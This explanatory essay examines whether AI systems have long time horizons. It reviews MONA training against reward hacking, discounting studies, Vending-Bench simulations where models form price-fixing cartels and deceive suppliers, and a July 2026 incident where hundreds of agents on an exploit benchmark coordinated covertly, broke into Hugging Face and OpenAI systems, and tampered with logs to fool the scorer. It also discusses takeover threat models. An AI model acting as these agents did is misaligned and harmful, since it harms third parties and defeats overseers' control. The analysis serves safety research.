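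How much MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval correctly gives the value of the best future that could follow an action, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, the system does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. It might surpass people if overseers are better at judging a proposed action than at thinking of one. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to change as systems learned strategies that people couldn't understand.

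MONA can fail if overseers try to improve their judgements by checking what happens after an action. In one variant of the loan test, the researchers approved each summary according to the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals came back because the model was again rewarded for the summary's effect on the decision. An overseer who let every plan run to the end and based approval on the results would recreate ordinary training. A business using MONA would therefore have to give up the evidence from real results, as it would under Barak's proposal to keep deployment separate from training. It would also have to avoid choosing between MONA-trained models by their long-run results, because that would add an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

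MONA does not prevent reward hacks that need only one step. For example, a model given ten tests can write a program that hard-codes the ten expected answers. A developer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate, but a very capable system might do serious harm even in one small step. MONA also removes only the incentives that reinforcement learning would create. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training might still pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never rewarded.

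### Could MONA produce a system that cares about one action?

Mallen's January 2026 essay for Redwood Research considers what goal such training might produce. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode gets the same credit. A system that cares only about the credit for its present action would then behave exactly like one that cares about the whole episode, so training wouldn't favour either. MONA gives each action its own credit, so it favours a system that cares only about the present action. Mallen suggests that developers might use MONA to create such a system deliberately.

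He also suggests a way to avoid the loss in performance. Once developers had such a system, they could set the approval to zero for real work and tell the system that only the final result counts. Each action could then earn credit only by contributing to that result, so the system would be as useful as one that cared about the whole episode. But the system would have a separate interest at each action needed for a takeover, and little room to work out a joint plan across them. Mallen is not much reassured by this, or by the obstacles to cooperation between episodes.

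Removing the approval would also restore much of the incentive that MONA takes away. An early action that blocked the camera would again get credit for the second box. Any extra safety would then depend on the system's actions conflicting with each other after the system had gained control of the rewards, when it could choose each action to get the highest credit for that action alone. Mallen's proposal also assumes that MONA changes what a system cares about, but the three tests measured only what the systems did. He thinks this kind of goal is somewhat less plausible if an action is a single token, since a system can hardly work out the best way to earn credit for every token. It might not need to, because it could reuse most of its reasoning from one action to the next.

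### Asking language models about delayed money

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the time horizons of language models by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. They compared two formulas for how value falls with delay. Exponential discounting multiplies the value by the same factor every month, as the discount factor does in training. Hyperbolic discounting divides it by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a constant, so value falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

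Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's choices tend to do, and that the hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. If a reward loses half its value in the first year, it keeps 17 percent of its value after five years under hyperbolic discounting and 3 percent under exponential discounting. The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a curve doesn't show how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter with a discount rate k of 1 per month values $1,000 in five years at about $16, while an exponential discounter that takes off 1 percent a month values it at about $547. The researchers also excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis.

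Hyperbolic discounters are unreliable long-term planners. One that values a reward a year away at half its amount prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next year, but prefers $1,500 in six years to $1,000 in five. After five years, it will switch to preferring the $1,000. A system that discounted this way might plan to behave well for years to gain power, but abandon the plan for a smaller, earlier reward.

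Later studies disagree about how patient the models are. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found values of k below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. With delays in days, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for a person and after more than 200 for the models. But *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which language models were less patient than people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the expected pattern of waiting more often when the wait was shorter or paid better. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

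Another experiment tested whether 30 models could apply a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone whose time horizon was between one and five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Leading models such as o3 and GPT-5.4 chose it at least 95 percent of the time, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. This is a failure to reason about time, not evidence of how much weight the model gives the future. The same failure may affect Qwen3-4B's other answers about delayed money.

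Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's choices by altering its internal activity. They found a direction in this activity that separated short-term from long-term answers, and pushing the activity along it raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. The model's longer written answers also shifted from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy. Pushing harder made the writing worse. The experiment shows that this direction affects how the model weighs the near and distant future when it answers a user, but the direction may simply represent the kind of advice the user wants.

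A chatbot quoted in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gave a similar explanation. When asked how it had chosen between small sums at different dates, it said it had no use for money and had estimated a typical human discount rate from published research. Chatbots' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, but this one is plausible because pretraining data contain many studies of human impatience.

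### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

Even a stable preference in a questionnaire may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and derived rankings that predicted about 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

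Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could evidently produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

The outcomes in this experiment had nothing to do with time, and a preference might affect choices between actions even if it doesn't affect effort. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the second point. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

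Preferences can also change when several considerations compete. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers to simple questions with their play in games of one to five rounds. The models gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the questions, but almost none in the games.

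Inferring a time horizon from behaviour is difficult because different causes can produce the same behaviour. A player may contribute little to a shared fund because it doesn't care about its partner, discounts later rounds, or fails to think beyond the present one. Abels and colleagues estimate all of these together, with one number for discounting and another for the probability that the model looks only one round ahead. However, a five-round game can provide very little evidence about whether a model cares about next year.

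These results make *Utility Engineering*'s findings about power harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues scored possible outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models of all sizes had a moderate preference for power that didn't involve coercion, while larger models increasingly rejected coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

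### A simulated year in business

A researcher can also give a model a long assignment instead of asking it about the future. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It can search for products, email suppliers, and check its stock and money. It also directs a second AI agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward. In Andon Labs' later version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after one simulated year.

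Models have become much better at Vending-Bench. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average balance of just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models can therefore choose early actions for their results many simulated months later. *AutoVend* (2026), a larger test of the same kind, points out that the final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded.

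The models' emails and notes are more informative, especially in the Arena version, where several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and showed none of its predecessors' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but earned less. Both kinds of behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It once planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

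That plan is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, though on the small scale of a vending machine business. Fable 5 needed a fairly broad world model to form it, including the rival's need for stock and how that need could give Fable 5 influence over the rival's prices. It also needed some patience, since the benefits of a dependent customer come gradually. But Andon Labs found no such plans from Opus 4.8, which had the same assignment. A year-long goal and a good understanding of business evidently don't determine whether a model seeks this kind of power.

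Later models behaved differently again. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a summer contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. In September, Andon Labs found no collusion between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, though all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

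Broken truces could be evidence of a model's time horizon. Suppose two sellers each earn $6 a day under a truce. A seller that undercuts the other earns $10 that day, but the resulting price war leaves both with $3 a day for the rest of the year. With N days left, keeping the truce earns 6N and breaking it earns 10 + 3(N − 1), so the truce is worth keeping until the last two days. A seller that cares only about today would break it at once. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's early undercutting looks short-sighted, but it might also have undercut because it expected the others to do so first, or not to notice.

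The simulated year is a weak test of whether a model has long-term goals of its own. The goal comes from the instructions, and the whole year fits into one run with one final score. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has as much reason to build up its business as one that cares about the distant future. Nothing it does can bring a benefit after the year ends, so a model with longer-term goals has no opportunity to reveal them. Every run also lasts a year, so the runs can't be used to compare short and long goals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that models in one contest knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated ruthlessness as part of a game.

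Real businesses have been harder for AI agents. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. All 15 companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per company on advertising. Over 77 hours, spending little was a better strategy than trying to win customers, and a plan to make a competitor dependent would hardly have had time to work.

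## Observed behaviour: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Like the models that ran vending machines, they started with an assigned task, but they went far beyond it. Investigators could later read the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

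The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days examining records on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as their report, in August.

### The test and its impossible tasks

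The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI can exploit flaws in software. Each task names a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But some of the named flaws can't be used to get the flag, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

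From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some found they could use it to leave each other messages.

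OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on this message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, according to OpenAI's technical report.

### From 8 to 13 July

Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the store that held the notes. The rebuild erased them, but the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. On 8 July, soon after testing resumed, agents found a new way to communicate. One agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

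The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the program. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they thought this would not be enough. On 9 July, a new agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began to assign work. Hundreds of agents were soon looking for ways to make the scorer accept a flag they had obtained by cheating.

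Some of the agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July it found a way to read private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. By the next morning, agents controlled much more of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

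At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Over the following week, agents also broke further into OpenAI's research systems. This set off an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

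### What the agents modelled and what they got wrong

An ExploitGym task requires an agent to understand one program and one flaw, but these agents modelled more than that. They worked out which other agents had the same task, how much budget each had left and who was responsible for which job. They set up mailboxes and rules for asking one another to wait. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

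Some agents also considered how outsiders would see their actions. One thought of emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another refused because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that refused was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

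The agents' most consequential mistake was to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They had got that impression from the research paper on ExploitGym, which they had read, and from their instructions. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already calculated. The attack on Hugging Face therefore could not have improved their scores.

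A more accurate world model would have made these agents less dangerous. They knew enough about the test to expect the check, but didn't know that OpenAI had left it out. An agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test, and wanted only to pass, could have submitted its flag on the first night and stopped. It would still have cheated, but it would have had no reason to attack anyone.

The agents made smaller mistakes too. The coordinator with the large budget hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs under test, and seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. Some agents confidently but wrongly predicted from very few examples when their machines would next restart. The agents also gave little thought to the people who might stop them. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided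 to wait until it recovered. These mistakes fit METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which had said in June that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at software work that is easy to check.

### How far ahead the agents were aiming

Most of the agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and list every reason each agent gave.

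| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The model labelled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

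The agents worked for days, but this doesn't show that they cared about anything after the test. The attack was also fast enough to fit within a horizon that ended with the test, since the agents went from reading private files to running commands on the servers in only about 11 hours. The attack is a real example of power-seeking, in Carlsmith's sense, by agents that had a short deadline and could gain power quickly.

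The agents' lack of concern about being discovered by people also suggests a short horizon. They often tried to get past automated security checks, and some tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but they very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A system with plans for the next ten years would have had more to lose from being discovered. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model that had powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered the rest.

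However, a patient agent would have had good reason to stay out of the attack. The investigators' records came from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of intrusion. These were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched, so the records provide little evidence about agents that did neither. If all copies of the research model shared a long-term goal, it should have appeared among the attackers too, but a goal that only a few agents had acquired might not have.

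Some agents aimed at results beyond the end of their own runs. They arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that sending the information would be altruistic. The horizon was still short, because others would have benefited within hours or days. But a system that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

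### Score-seeking, loyalty or a collective goal

Score-seeking is a better explanation for the agents' attack on Hugging Face than for their help to one another. If each agent had cared only about its own score, we would expect many to have used the others' discoveries and left the risks to them. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of this. Agents freely shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. Some also volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own chances, often after a coordinator recruited them because their budgets were nearly used up.

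The volunteers often gave up little by making these sacrifices. Many thought they had already failed, because they had seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to penalize them for it. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and that ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain three in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile even if the agent values another agent's pass at only about 0.7 percent of its own.

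When agents had more to lose, some put their own scores first. The agent that had proposed sending back information about the scorer prepared a more ambitious version of the experiment for its own submission. It deleted the experiment after estimating that the risk of spoiling its answer was above 10 percent and the possible benefit below 5 percent. Another agent, with a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit. It agreed after deciding that its own prospects were probably close to zero.

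The cooperation may also have been partly a habit from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but it found that agents had sometimes improvised other channels during training and that training had reinforced this. An agent with such a habit might follow a peer's request without caring about the peer. One agent seemed to act more from obedience than loyalty. It recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

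The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in its 2026 commentary on the investigation, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compares the agents to ones that follow functional decision theory. An agent following this theory chooses as though it were also deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by sharing a discovery, while each of 699 others gains 0.01 points. An agent that takes the others' choices as given would expect to lose 1 point by sharing. One that assumes all 700 will choose as it does would expect a net gain of about 6 points, because the others would share their discoveries too.

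By this reasoning, agents could cooperate even if each wanted only a high score for itself. It is harder to explain why agents that expected to fail still helped, since nothing the others shared could help them succeed. They might have been following a policy they would have chosen before they knew their prospects. Or they might have wanted high scores for every copy of their model, a possibility that Woodruff and Mallen raised in March.

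Don't Worry About the Vase also describes a secondary motive, to gain knowledge and capabilities for the group. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the collective. One noted that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests how training could produce this motive. A system rewarded for success in training might come to want to succeed at its current task, to do what has worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general.

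The desire for general capabilities matters most for the time horizon because it could continue after the test. But the July attack is weak evidence of whether the agents had this desire, since access to Hugging Face also seemed useful for passing. The coordinator's loss of interest suggests that this agent, at least, wanted access only to get a score. The evidence best fits agents that mainly wanted to pass and also had a tendency to cooperate, a tendency that showed most clearly when their own chances of passing were poor.

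### What the investigators could establish

The figures for the attack are more reliable than the explanations of it. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what determined the agents' actions. They also had no access to the main research model, so they could not test it in new situations, such as by offering it lasting access to a company's servers that would do nothing for its score.

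They had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

The investigation was also limited in scope. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what they later did in OpenAI's own systems. A single incident can show that hundreds of agents can attack a real company together without any known long-term goal, but not how often this would happen or what the same agents would do if they stood to gain more than a test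 score.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from peers. In later tests, running the models with a public product's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on circumstances, but rare behaviour can still matter when thousands of agents share a channel, since the main message board began with a single agent.

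### Whether this kind of misalignment threatens humanity

In July, before either account appeared, Redwood Research published an analysis of what the attack meant for the risk of AI takeover. Some people had found the attack frightening because the agents had done something strongly unwanted. Others were less worried because the agents seemed absorbed in one task and had no apparent long-term plan. Redwood Research agreed that the behaviour looked like score-seeking and that this was less dangerous than scheming, but thought the second group was too optimistic about the future.

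One of its concerns was that AI companies will rely on such systems to do safety research. A system that wants a high score might produce work that only looks successful, and people might not notice in time. The other concern was that a much more capable system might take over to secure its score, which Mallen had already raised in May. The July agents had broken through the defences of two companies without much hesitation. Similar agents might break through a whole society's defences if those were just as weak relative to the agents' abilities.

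Redwood Research also saw the attack as evidence that AI systems will use strategies they never learned in training, since it guessed that OpenAI had never rewarded a model for hacking another company. The August reports weaken this argument a little, because they show that parts of the attack, though not its scale, were familiar to the model. During training in May, an agent had used someone else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for breaking out of the limits of their tasks, the kind of reinforcement that MONA tries to prevent.

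The reports also give less support to one of Redwood Research's reasons for reassurance, that score-seeking systems seem less likely than schemers to work together against people. Hundreds of agents did so, and none alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting one. But these agents had no reason to expect a better score for reporting the others, unlike the score-seeking monitors that Mallen describes.

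A reader of the analysis objected that people had inferred the score-seeking motive rather than observed it. The reader accepted that the attack showed extreme pursuit of a goal in one test, but not that the models had the same goal in other situations or a lasting drive for power. The reader considered the path from score-seeking to takeover a coherent theory that this incident did not establish. The agents' reasoning, published later, answers part of the objection, because many of them wrote explicitly about how to satisfy the scorer. It does not show whether they had a lasting drive for power.

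Redwood Research did not claim to have shown such a drive. Its argument requires only that more capable systems keep pursuing scores in the same way and eventually find that takeover is the best means of getting them. The July attack supports the first part more than the second. The agents sought access they could gain within hours, for a test that would be over in days, whereas a takeover would probably require much more patience or much greater ability.

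### Evidence about long-term power

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests. In June, shortly before the attack, it reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power".

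The July attack is consistent with both statements. It was a far larger case of agents exceeding their permissions on hard tasks, and they seem to have gained power for the sake of the test. Still, METR could only report the cases it knew of, and companies can be slow to recognise what their agents are doing. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

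Reports of other incidents followed. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), these agents used invented human identities to manipulate people. Moody also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks and, in May, began impersonating one of its administrators.

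These agents used knowledge of people much more than the July attackers did. The attackers had considered emailing a dataset's owner but rejected the plan as social engineering. The incidents are further evidence that agents have broad world models and will use them without permission. But because the incidents happened during assigned tasks or tests, they aren't a clear counterexample to METR's finding about long-term power.

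The agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems from 13 to 19 July may be more informative. They gained administrator access to a research cluster after most of the Hugging Face attackers had stopped. Their behaviour would fit the pattern of the earlier attack if they wanted that access only to pass the test, but wanting to keep it for later use would be the first evidence from this incident of a goal that extended beyond the test.
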